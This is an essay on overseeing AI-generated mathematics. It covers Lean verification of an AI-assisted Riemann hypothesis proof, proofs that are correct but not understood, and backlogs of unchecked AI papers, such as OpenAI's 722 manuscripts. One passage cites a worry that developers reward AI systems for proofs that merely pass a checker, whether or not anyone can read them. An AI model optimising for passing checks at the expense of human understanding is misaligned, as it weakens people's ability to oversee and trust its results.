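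Their finding doesn't undermine the Lean theorem, since a kernel has checked that theorem's own proof. People who want to learn from the written version or borrow a step from it have reason to worry, because a kernel may never have checked that step.

The post is favourable overall. Lean code is important evidence of whether a theorem is correct, but people have to run the tests before they can rely on it.

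### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that these other points all have real part ½. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be.

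On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Alpöge had steered the work towards the right setting, and by his own account Claude then far outpaced him. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper to referee. A version in ordinary mathematical prose would run to more than 250,000 pages by Alpöge's estimate, Pagel writes, and no human has read the Lean version.

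The next day, after working through the four Xena tests, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

For the first, they could use the formal statement of the hypothesis that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had written for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Experts in Lean and number theory had already reviewed it. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

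The statement excludes 1 because of a convention like the one about subtraction. The zeta function has no value at 1, but in Lean it must have one. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause guide to the formal statements, Loeffler's first version left the exclusion out, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg found the problem by reading the one-line statement, before any proof existed. Mathlib's construction of the function divides by zero at 1, and because Lean defines 1/0 as 0, the function's value there is about −0.977. If the value had been 0, then 1 would have been a zero in the wrong place and the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Since it isn't 0, the exclusion makes no difference, and Lean can prove that the versions with and without it are equivalent.

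The second test went quickly because many people joined in. Dozens of them compiled the code and got the same proof file.

For the third, the communities wrote a short file stating the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found them identical. This comparison guards against an author redefining a word so that a familiar-looking statement means something else, which would be hard to spot in 17 million lines. One of the programs, comparator, also checks the axioms. According to its page on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software, the user lists the theorems to compare and the axioms the proof may use. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirms that the copy of Mathlib used in the proof was identical, byte for byte, to the official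 one.

For the fourth test, volunteers exported the proof as inert data, so that no hidden instructions could run, and gave it to several kernels. Nanoda took 28 minutes on a large machine, and con-leche took just over three. All the kernels that returned a result accepted the proof.

A few attempts to check the proof gave no result. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean couldn't handle one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files until he raised the limit. It is mildly reassuring that the programs stopped and reported a problem when they couldn't finish.

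Claude was involved in nearly every stage. It found most of the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This would be a serious weakness if the certificate depended on Claude's judgement, but Lean's official kernel and nanoda also accepted the proof, and anyone can download the files and repeat the run.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof independently. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he compiled all the files Alpöge had published, searched them for hidden assumptions, and listed the axioms, which were the three standard ones. He then ran every file through Lean's kernel again and used nanoda to check the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems on which the result depends. All the checks finished without errors on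 21 November.

Rubinstein's work also covers more than the communities' certificate, which is only about the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code proves five theorems, three of which concern Dirichlet L-functions. The statements of those three come from the release, so they had not had the years of scrutiny that Mathlib's statement had. Rubinstein published all five statements and explained why they mean what they should. *The Twenty Lines* shows why somebody had to read them closely. Two of the three cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. With "at least 0" instead, both would be false, because some L-functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0.

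On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original's length, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. By the next day Rubinstein had checked the compact edition with six kernels in a five-hour run, and all six accepted it. But the new proof uses a different version of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the main definitions were unchanged but some of the underlying ones were different, and nobody had formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

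The shorter proof makes a human reading conceivable. The times below assume ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 working days a year:

| Text | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's proof | 17,000,000 | About 24 years |
| Sernau's readable edition | 300,000 | About five months |
| Sernau's compact edition | 76,000 | About five weeks |
| The five statements, their definitions and the axioms | About 24 | Four minutes |

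Ten seconds is surely too fast to follow the argument, and the last row leaves out the underlying Mathlib definitions. But a reader who spent an hour on each of the 24 lines would still finish in three days. Someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true can stop there and rely on the kernels to check the rest.

### Which of the four questions Lean answers

An overseer wants to know whether a result is correct, whether it is the result people wanted, whether anyone understands it, and whether there is still time to act on the answer. Lean checks correctness better than any referee could. Some doubt is always possible, since six kernels might share a fault or set theory might contain a contradiction, but such a contradiction would also threaten most of the mathematics humans have written.

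Lean only helps with the second question, by reducing what a person has to read and making sure that nobody has swapped the statement for another. How much this helps varies by theorem. At ten seconds a line, reading the 5,600 lines of definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem would take two working days. A careful specialist might need weeks, still far less than the decades mathematicians spent on the original proof. Yet when the Xena post appeared, its author knew of nobody who had read them all. A faster kernel would not help, because the obstacle is finding someone with the right knowledge who is willing to do a dull job.

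The kernel's result doesn't help answer the third question. The Lean and Mathlib communities were fully confident in the Riemann proof while still looking forward to other people explaining its ideas.

Lean can make a large difference to the fourth. Mathematicians had a reliable verdict on the Riemann hypothesis within about a day, whereas a journal would typically have needed more than a year, so anyone who wanted to build on the theorem could first find out whether it was sound. That speed depended on dozens of volunteers who set aside other work because the problem was famous. OpenAI's October manuscripts attracted less help. Five weeks after their release, nobody had systematically run the same tests on the Lean code.

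## Proofs that are correct but not understood

Lean's kernel accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had written the argument out for human readers. Many mathematicians think such a proof lacks something important. If they are right, an overseer who knows only that the kernel accepted the proof is also missing something important.

### What understanding adds to correctness

The best-known account of what a correct proof can lack is William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics*, written in 1993. Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist, thought mathematicians' job was to help people understand mathematics, not to meet a quota of theorems. He compared counting theorems to the mistake of computer beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't really want the list.

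A correct proof stays correct even if everybody forgets it, but understanding belongs to a person or a community, comes in degrees and can disappear. People who understand why a result holds can explain it and extend it to cases the proof doesn't cover.

A simple example is the proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Suppose this is true for some n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so it is also true for n + 1. It is true for 1, and therefore for every n. A reader can confirm each step and still not know what odd numbers have to do with squares.

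You can make an n by n square of dots one size larger by adding a row of n dots, a column of n dots and one dot in the corner, which is 2n + 1 dots altogether. The odd numbers are the borders that turn each square into the next. Someone who sees this can go on to cubes without help. Three faces of n² dots, three edges of n dots and one corner dot turn one cube into the next, so the border has 3n² + 3n + 1 dots.

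People can also understand the same concept in several ways. Thurston listed seven ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object and the view of a graph through increasingly powerful microscopes. He noted that the differences begin to disappear when people write these ideas as formal definitions. A formal proof may therefore preserve very little of what its author understood.

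*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) warns that people often quote Thurston's essay out of context. He was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for never fully publishing the proof of a major theorem, so he had a personal reason to rank ideas above written detail. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about judging other people's needs by his own. Their warning is fair, because readers with less talent may need every detail on paper before they can understand the idea.

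Still, mathematicians may have most of their work left to do after a proof has been checked. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines that a computer produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important.

### Tao's five stages

In his August paper, Tao divides solving a mathematical problem into five stages. He starts with the simple goal of solving as many problems as possible, asks how that could go wrong, and adds a stage to prevent each failure.

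| Stage | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Producing a proof | The problem stays open |
| Verifying it | Wrong solutions pile up |
| Explaining it | Nobody understands the proof, including the person who prompted the AI system |
| Getting other mathematicians to accept and digest it | The result never enters their own work |
| Absorbing it into the standard theory | Students never learn it in its best form |

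Only the first of these was an explicit goal. Mathematicians could leave the others unstated because the person who produced a proof usually understood it and wanted to tell people about it. AI systems speed up the first two stages much more than the last two, which depend on other people's attention. Tao argues that authors and their tools can encourage acceptance but can't produce it alone. In the final stage, which is the slowest, mathematicians replace the first proof with the right one, state the result in its natural generality and connect it to related results. Tao considers this stage the most valuable, and points out that AI systems learned mathematics from the work it produced.

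A process can't go faster than its slowest stage. A weekly seminar that met 30 times a year would need more than 23 years to give one session to each of the 700-odd papers that OpenAI released in October. Many seminars could share the papers, but each would need people who know the subject and are willing to put off their own work.

Tao expects AI systems to get better at writing, which would make their proofs easier to understand. Sahai finds that the systems he has worked with already produce beautiful new ideas, so their proofs needn't be opaque. But Tao also worries about proofs that read too smoothly. Human authors tend to leave signs of what they found hard, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Tao learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his papers, and still has a page from 1991 covered in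 his own frustrated notes.

Difficult papers can also put readers off. Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. His papers assumed a lot of unstated background, and within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the subject. Thurston thought plenty of good questions remained. He blamed the difficulty of his papers and other mathematicians' feeling that he would leave them nothing to prove. A single fast human was enough to drive others away from a field, though AI systems that explain their work better might not have the same effect.

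Tao proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof as incomplete if no human can explain it, even when a proof assistant has verified it. This rule makes sense if a proof is supposed to contribute to a field, but it would be strange for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

### Knowing what to ask

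Perhaps most people are in that position. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that it doesn't work for them to ask a question, let an AI system answer it, have a kernel check the answer, and leave understanding to those who enjoy it. He writes that people who lack crucial understanding can't figure out what they need to know. The mathematical question a non-mathematician asks is probably not the one whose answer would help them most, which is why applied mathematics often takes close collaboration.

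Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system for the order of treatment that gives patients the shortest average wait. The system answers that doctors should always treat the quickest case first, and a proof checker confirms the proof. The answer is correct, but a patient with a serious condition that takes hours to treat may now wait all day. The proof works because, whenever a long case comes just before a short one, swapping them shortens the second patient's wait by more than it lengthens the first's, so the average falls. This reasoning doesn't depend on how ill anyone is. A manager who understands it will see that she should have asked for something else, but one who knows only that the proof was confirmed may not realise this until seriously ill patients have waited too long.

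This makes understanding part of oversight. A kernel can check whether an answer follows, but people have to choose the question, notice when it was the wrong one and know when the answer no longer applies. Mathematicians face the same problem in their own research. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis recalls that one of his theorems was easy both to state and to prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts to express it. Calegari makes a similar point about whole fields. He thinks it is as naive to believe that number theory would be finished if AI solved every problem in the Langlands program, one of its largest research programmes, as to believe that the periodic table finished chemistry.

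Cohn overstates when he writes that nobody can find the right question without understanding. A patient who knows no pharmacology can sensibly ask whether a drug is safe during pregnancy. An AI system could also suggest questions, and recognising a good question is easier than thinking of one. But somebody still has to judge whether the suggestions leave out anything important. Cohn accepts that human knowledge is a patchwork with enormous gaps. Someone involved in the decision should know what the result depends on and where it stops applying, but an overseer doesn't need to follow every line of the proof.

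### The four-colour theorem

Long before current AI systems existed, mathematicians argued about proofs that nobody could read. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to give regions that share a border different colours on any flat map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Gonthier's *Formal Proof* uses it to explain the modern one.

Suppose that some maps need five colours, and consider one with as few regions as possible. A counting argument shows that, after some tidying, at least one region has five neighbours or fewer. If it has three, erasing one of its borders gives a map with fewer regions, so four colours are enough for the new map. When the border is put back, the region's three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free for the region. So the original map didn't need five colours, contradicting the assumption. Kempe handled four neighbours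 in a similar way, but he made a mistake with five that nobody noticed for ten years.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced the troublesome five-sided region with nearly 2,000 larger patterns. They showed that every map must contain at least one of them, and used a computer to show that a smallest counterexample can't contain any. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) stresses that the computer checked a finite list that people had already identified. But the list was far too long to check by hand. Even in a simplified proof from 1995, 137 of the 633 patterns involve about 20 million cases each. At one second per case, checking those 137 patterns would take a person about 87 years without sleep.

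The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey this proof, meaning go through all of it and see that it works. The idea of surveying a proof comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who, according to *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026), connected it to people's ability to reproduce a proof and recognise it as the same one. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem introduced an empirical element into mathematics, because people were trusting the result of a computer run. Secco and Pereira (2017) describe how philosophers then debated whether the computer's work was a proof or an experiment.

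Tymoczko's objection combines a worry about trust with one about understanding. Gonthier and his colleagues dealt with the first in 2005, when they completed a formal proof of the whole theorem in the proof assistant Coq. Thurston thought the controversy came from a desire to understand the proof as well as know the result, and that trust had never been the main issue. Later events support him. Two decades after Appel and Haken's proof, Thomas, who had helped to simplify it, still described the result as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Mathematicians are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours are enough.

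Kempe's proof of the four color theorem was easy to follow but wrong, which shows that a readable argument can mislead people for years. Yet it also gave later mathematicians the idea they needed to prove the theorem. The computer's part of the 1976 proof established that the theorem is true but explained much less about why than Kempe's idea did.

Formal proofs can still teach people something. Gonthier's group found a new way to define what makes a map flat because they had to make every step explicit. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, describes submitting a proof about magic squares to a journal, where a reviewer doubted it and advised him to formalise it in Lean. AI agents did most of the typing, but to finish the last step he had to state a claim that his manuscript had used without proving. In both cases people learned by deciding what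 the code had to prove. An AI system that makes those decisions alone saves people work, but they may not learn what they would have learned by making the decisions themselves.

In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) accepts computer proofs like Appel and Haken's because people devised the strategy and could explain it to each other. He fears that AI systems will produce proofs too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime. He expects this because developers reward a system when its proof passes the proof checker, whether or not anyone can read it. The incentive is real, but it is too early to call any particular proof unreadable, because a far shorter rewrite of the 17-million-line Riemann proof appeared five days after the original.

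### A proof spread over a hundred authors

The classification of finite simple groups is hard to survey for a different reason. Humans wrote all of the original proof, but it is spread across hundreds of articles by about a hundred mathematicians. According to Fukui, no referee ever read all of it. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, although one case was still open. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that case in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages, and other specialists are still writing a shorter proof of the whole theorem.

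Each part had an author who understood it, and a mathematician with a question could ask that person or somebody who had learned from them. Thurston thought that most mathematical knowledge exists in the minds and relationships of people working on a topic, with written documents as support. This lets a community understand a proof that is too large for any one member, but the understanding is easily lost. Thurston believed that by 1993 few people understood foliations as well as specialists had in his early years, although the papers were still in the library.

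The 1983 announcement also shows how a community can be wrong about what it knows, because specialists can each understand their own part while nobody clearly sees what is missing. A kernel is good at finding such gaps because it rejects a proof with a missing case, even if many experts believe someone else has dealt with that case.

### The rule at the *Annals of Mathematics*

Plus magazine reports that the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, originally had teams of referees thoroughly check the computer sections of proofs. That policy broke down over the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that twelve referees worked on it for years until they were exhausted and quit. Full publication took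 nearly eight years.

The editors then changed the rule. Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page states that the journal considers computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems. The human part of such a proof reduces the original problem to one a computer can handle, and referees check this part in the traditional way. They may not check the computer part line by line. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) ask for enough detail that experts can validate a proof and independent researchers can examine the relevant calculations.

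The *Annals* rule is a compromise about checking, but it also preserves some understanding. An author has to know why the computer's answer would settle the problem in order to write the human part, and a referee has to follow that explanation. Readers then know what the calculation is for, even if they can't understand the calculation itself.

An AI-written Lean proof may have no human-written part. Levent Alpöge released no written argument for the Riemann hypothesis, partly because he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics. A kernel can check such a proof more thoroughly than the twelve Kepler referees could have. But under the *Annals* rule, a traditional referee would have nothing to read.

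### AI and human proofs of Euclid

Mathematicians often complain that AI proofs are hard to follow. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a measurable difference between AI and human proofs that might explain this. They had AI models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did it once each. With each proposition, the models received a list of what they could cite, including the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. They did not receive the human proofs, which came from Thomas Heath's English translation.

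The researchers measured the similarity of two proofs of the same proposition by dividing the number of items both cite by the number at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C, D and E, they share two of five items, so their similarity is 0.4. On average, proofs from the three Opus runs had a similarity of about 0.68 to one another and 0.37 to Heath's proofs.

The AI proofs relied more on basic material. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Heath's. Heath's proof of Proposition 5.18, about ratios, uses three earlier theorems, while the AI proof goes back to the definition of proportion and shares no citations with Heath's. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

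In the final Opus results, about 68% of the AI proofs made the same argument as Heath in more or less detail, and another 5% had identical citations. Only about 27% used a different argument.

The headline figure of 0.68 compares one model with itself, so it can't show that AI systems share a style, though Li and colleagues found the same general pattern when they compared different models. They also had only one human baseline, and two human authors might differ from each other as much as Opus differs from Heath. Since the *Elements* leaves many definitions uncited, some of the extra citations probably come from spelling out steps that Euclid took for granted.

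The study provides even less evidence about readability, because nobody tested readers. Li and colleagues infer that the AI proofs may be harder to follow because they refer to more distant material and their citations depend more on one another. That is plausible for an expert who knows the later theorems, but a beginner who has learned only the definitions might prefer the AI version. To find out, researchers would have to give people both kinds of proof and ask them to explain the result or apply it to a new case. Even then, short proofs in elementary geometry might reveal little about how readable OpenAI's 166 pages on the Navier–Stokes equations are.

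### Two dissents

Timothy Gowers agrees with much of the Fields medallists' declaration and thinks mathematics is in crisis. But in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to the declaration's claim that solving problems is only a tool for gaining understanding. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want understanding and use problems to get it. He regards both attitudes as legitimate and doesn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong.

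He is right that a solution can be worth having on its own. A verified counterexample, for instance, stops people from spending years trying to prove a false conjecture. But even the problem-solvers on his spectrum have needed understanding to find their solutions, and other mathematicians have benefited from what they learned along the way. Cohn says that he worked for many years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska later won a Fields Medal for solving. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution opened up new work he could contribute to. An AI proof that nobody can follow would give the problem-solver an answer without those benefits.

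Gowers's own experience supports this. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing out the differences between successive cubes, which have the form 3n² + 3n + 1. He failed, but he understood the subject much better when he later studied it at school. His objection is about what mathematicians should want, but an overseer may need the understanding whether or not mathematicians want it.

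In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols, then to computer-assisted proofs and to arguments as large as the classification of finite simple groups. They routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this could usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding.

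The history supports Nguyen on all of this, and it rules out any standard that requires one person to hold a whole proof in mind. But the mathematicians who wrote the parts of the classification understood them, so there was a group that collectively understood the proof from the start. With an AI proof, that group has to form afterwards, and its members must be willing to spend years on a theorem that somebody else has already announced. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that many mathematicians would rather work on something else.

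Nguyen also points out that people use satellite navigation without any expertise and don't mourn the skills it replaced. Drivers can rely on it because engineers understand the system well enough to know when its signals will be unreliable and to repair it when it fails. If nobody understood it, drivers could still follow the directions, but they would have no one to ask when the directions were wrong.

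## Relying on results that nobody has fully checked

People can use proofs that nobody understands, and also proofs that nobody has checked. The more unchecked results there are, the more tempting it is to use them.

### How a backlog forms

Suppose a field receives *a* new papers each month and its members can check *c* of them. The backlog then changes by *a* − *c* each month. A field that receives 50 papers and can check 50 keeps up. If AI tools raise the number of new papers to 80 and nothing else changes, the backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 360 after a year, even though members check as carefully as before. If the field then doubled its checking to 100 papers a month, it would need another 18 months to clear the backlog, because 80 new papers would still arrive each month.

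Real fields are more complicated. AI tools can raise c as well as a, but mathematicians who spend time prompting a model may referee less, which lowers c. Some papers could stay unchecked forever without harming anyone. Correctness and understanding also need separate checking rates.

New results were probably arriving too fast even before AI. Weinreich writes that mathematicians were already producing knowledge faster than they could absorb it. Many good papers have never been cited, and editors often struggle to find a single referee even for great work.

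Work on the Erdős problems shows how cheaply people can now add to the results waiting to be checked. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, counted 652 open problems in the public database in August 2026. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes an AI agent that tried 353 of the open problems and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 each, the attempts would have cost about $106,000 in total. The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, so people mostly have to check that the nine formal statements match the original problems. The dozens of AI submissions that worry Tao are harder to deal with because many have no expert to vouch for them. A person who can't judge a proof can still generate and submit one in an afternoon, and a specialist may then need days to check it.

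Litt sees the same thing happening across mathematics. He plots the number of combinatorics papers posted online each week since late 2021, and calls the recent rise the start of a "massive explosion of mathematical outputs". Other areas show a similar but less dramatic rise. He is much less sure how many of the extra papers are correct or interesting, or whether anyone engages with them.

Litt's scenario for the next few years assumes that universities keep rewarding people for papers and solved conjectures. In it, the best career strategy by 2027 is to repeatedly ask an AI system to pick a conjecture, resolve it and check the work, hoping that some attempts succeed. Litt says some people already produce several short papers a day this way. Those who don't care about correctness can produce far more, and almost nobody, including their authors, reads the papers.

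Counting papers exaggerates the problem when several contain the same result. Litt notes that three groups found very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture, a claim about sums of random quantities, at almost the same time. A referee who has checked one proof has already done most of the work of checking the other two.

Litt's evidence suggests that c could rise or fall. Mathematicians are asking and answering fewer questions on MathOverflow, a website where researchers help one another, and he thinks AI explains much of the decline since early 2025. Several colleagues have told him that they no longer discuss unfinished work, because somebody with a model could finish it first. This also gives colleagues less chance to spot mistakes. But he imagines that by 2028 AI systems can cheaply translate proofs into Lean, which exposes and repairs many gaps in older papers. He even doubts that people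 will still have to check that the formal statements match the intended theorems. If he is right, the backlog of unchecked proofs could shrink even as proofs that nobody understands keep accumulating.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. They reported progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress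 in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Reading the manuscripts takes much longer. At an assumed 20 hours each, about twice what a journal referee usually spends, 722 manuscripts would take 14,440 hours. That is about seven years for one person working 2,000 hours a year, or nearly 39 hours for each of the 372 problems. If 361 specialists read two manuscripts each, they could finish in a 40-hour week, but somebody would have to find that many suitable people willing to set aside their own work.

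About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The code can save a reader a lot of time if it states the paper's main theorem, which it usually does. Even if nobody needed to read the papers with code, the other 400 or so would still take one person about four years to read.

OpenAI had asked an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study how to publish the results, and it followed some of the group's recommendations. Nine leading mathematicians had set up the group in September. The company published the manuscripts with rules for revising and citing them, and with summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. It also promised to release more Lean code, and to fund workshops on understanding major AI results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

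A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of the papers the next day. Because of it, one paper's argument failed, and so did a construction on which the other two relied. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena, so no kernel had checked the faulty step. OpenAI published an explanation of the gap with each withdrawn paper and revised 14 other manuscripts. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and updated a citation, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI welcomed scrutiny and that the process was iterative, as with other research manuscripts.

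Many mathematicians admired the results. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses from the first few days. Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems, and found both solutions deeply creative. Hugo Duminil-Copin, whom Calegari quotes, wrote that the release included claimed solutions to every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. An expert can recognise a good idea quickly, so this admiration is good evidence that the manuscripts contain new ideas. It is weaker evidence that all the details are right, because nobody could have checked more than a small part of the release in those first few days.

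Others were angry. The Association for Human Mathematics said that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that posting over 700 files at once was a display of power. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and Tao reposted its statement.

The mathematician Sophie Huiberts (2026) makes more specific complaints in *This is normal bad work*, on Tao's blog. She objects that OpenAI failed to credit earlier ideas properly, spread 372 results over 719 files, left out code it had promised and published proofs that are "fiendishly hard to parse". She thinks whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new. She adds that some ChatGPT users had already found a few of the results and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published its own versions.

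Huiberts mainly defends professional standards, but bad writing and missing credit also slow down checking. A referee has to work out what is new before knowing where to look for mistakes. If an author doesn't say where a step comes from, readers may not realise that it depends on an earlier paper, so they won't know to recheck it when somebody finds an error in that paper.

OpenAI can fairly reply that it acts as other authors do. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that, after complaints about a smaller set of results in August, OpenAI said it took responsibility for their correctness and met the standards people expect of human mathematicians. Withdrawing a faulty paper within a day is also faster than many human authors manage. But human authors can't produce seven years of reading for their colleagues in one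 day, and rules that work for one paper at a time may not work for 722 at once.

### How errors spread

Suppose a new proof uses n earlier results, and each has the same chance e of being wrong, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all n are right is (1 − e)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The table uses two possible error rates from OpenAI's release:

| Earlier results used | Chance that at least one is wrong, at 3 errors in 722 | Chance that at least one is wrong, at 17 errors in 722 |
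|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 10 | 4% | 21% |
| 50 | 19% | 70% |
| 200 | 57% | 99% |

The lower rate includes only the three withdrawn manuscripts. The higher rate also includes the 14 revised ones, which overstates the errors, because replacing an old citation doesn't make a theorem false. At either rate, a small chance of error in each result becomes a large risk for a proof that relies on many results.

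None of these percentages is a real estimate. OpenAI found the three faulty manuscripts in a day, when people had read hardly any of the others, so there may be more. The errors also weren't spread evenly. Counting all three against the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code gives an error rate of about 0.8% for that group and raises the risk at 50 results from 19% to 32%.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a single sign error invalidated all three manuscripts. Papers that share a construction will probably be all correct or all wrong. Someone who relies on several of them therefore faces less risk than the formula gives, but if the papers are wrong, much more has to be withdrawn at once.

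The number of failed attempts also matters. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announced AI solutions are usually "a numerator without a denominator", because companies don't disclose how many problems their systems tried. OpenAI did disclose that number. To see why this helps, suppose a model writes correct proofs for 300 of 4,000 problems and faulty proofs for the other 3,700. A screening step that catches 99% of the faulty proofs still misses 37, which make up 11% of the 337 published results. A real model often gives up instead of writing a faulty proof, so the true figure could be much lower, but nobody can tell from the published papers alone.

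Finally, when a proof relies on a faulty result, mathematicians can often repair the error or manage with a weaker result. And most of the theorems they use are old ones that many people have tested, which are much safer to rely on than a new preprint.

People can now build on a new result before anyone has had time to check it. Weinreich reports that tens of sequel papers appeared within a week of the Jacobian counterexample, many of them with help from AI. That did little harm, because the counterexample is easy to verify. If the sequels had instead relied on a 100-page proof with a sign error on page 60, they could all have been wrong. OpenAI could easily find the two papers that depended on its faulty one because it had published all three. Other authors would find this harder, because citation databases show which papers mention a result but not which proofs depend on it.

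Human-written mathematics has similar problems. Mathematicians used the classification of finite simple groups for about two decades while its proof was incomplete, and were lucky that the missing case could be proved. Retraction Watch's *Weekend Reads* (2022) links to the story of a mathematician who withdrew a preprint 24 years after submitting it. Three withdrawals in 722 may be no worse than the record of human preprints. But one model wrote all the papers in OpenAI's release, so it may make the same kind of mistake in many of them, while the weaknesses of a thousand human authors probably vary more.

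### A true theorem that lost its use

A result can also lose its value without containing any error. Computer scientists often can't prove that a problem is hard, so they prove that it is hard if some widely believed hypothesis is true. One of the most popular was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the true-or-false variables in a certain kind of logical formula can take values that make the formula true. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Some methods were faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis was that the time any method needs still grows exponentially with n. A stronger version, SETH, was roughly that for formulas with longer clauses, no method is much faster than trying every combination.

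OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced the company's August results, also lists papers that followed them. In one, Saha, Xu and Ye study how to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart. A computer can compare every pair, but a million points make about 500 billion pairs. The paper proves that, if SETH is true, no method is much faster than comparing every pair once the points have enough coordinates.

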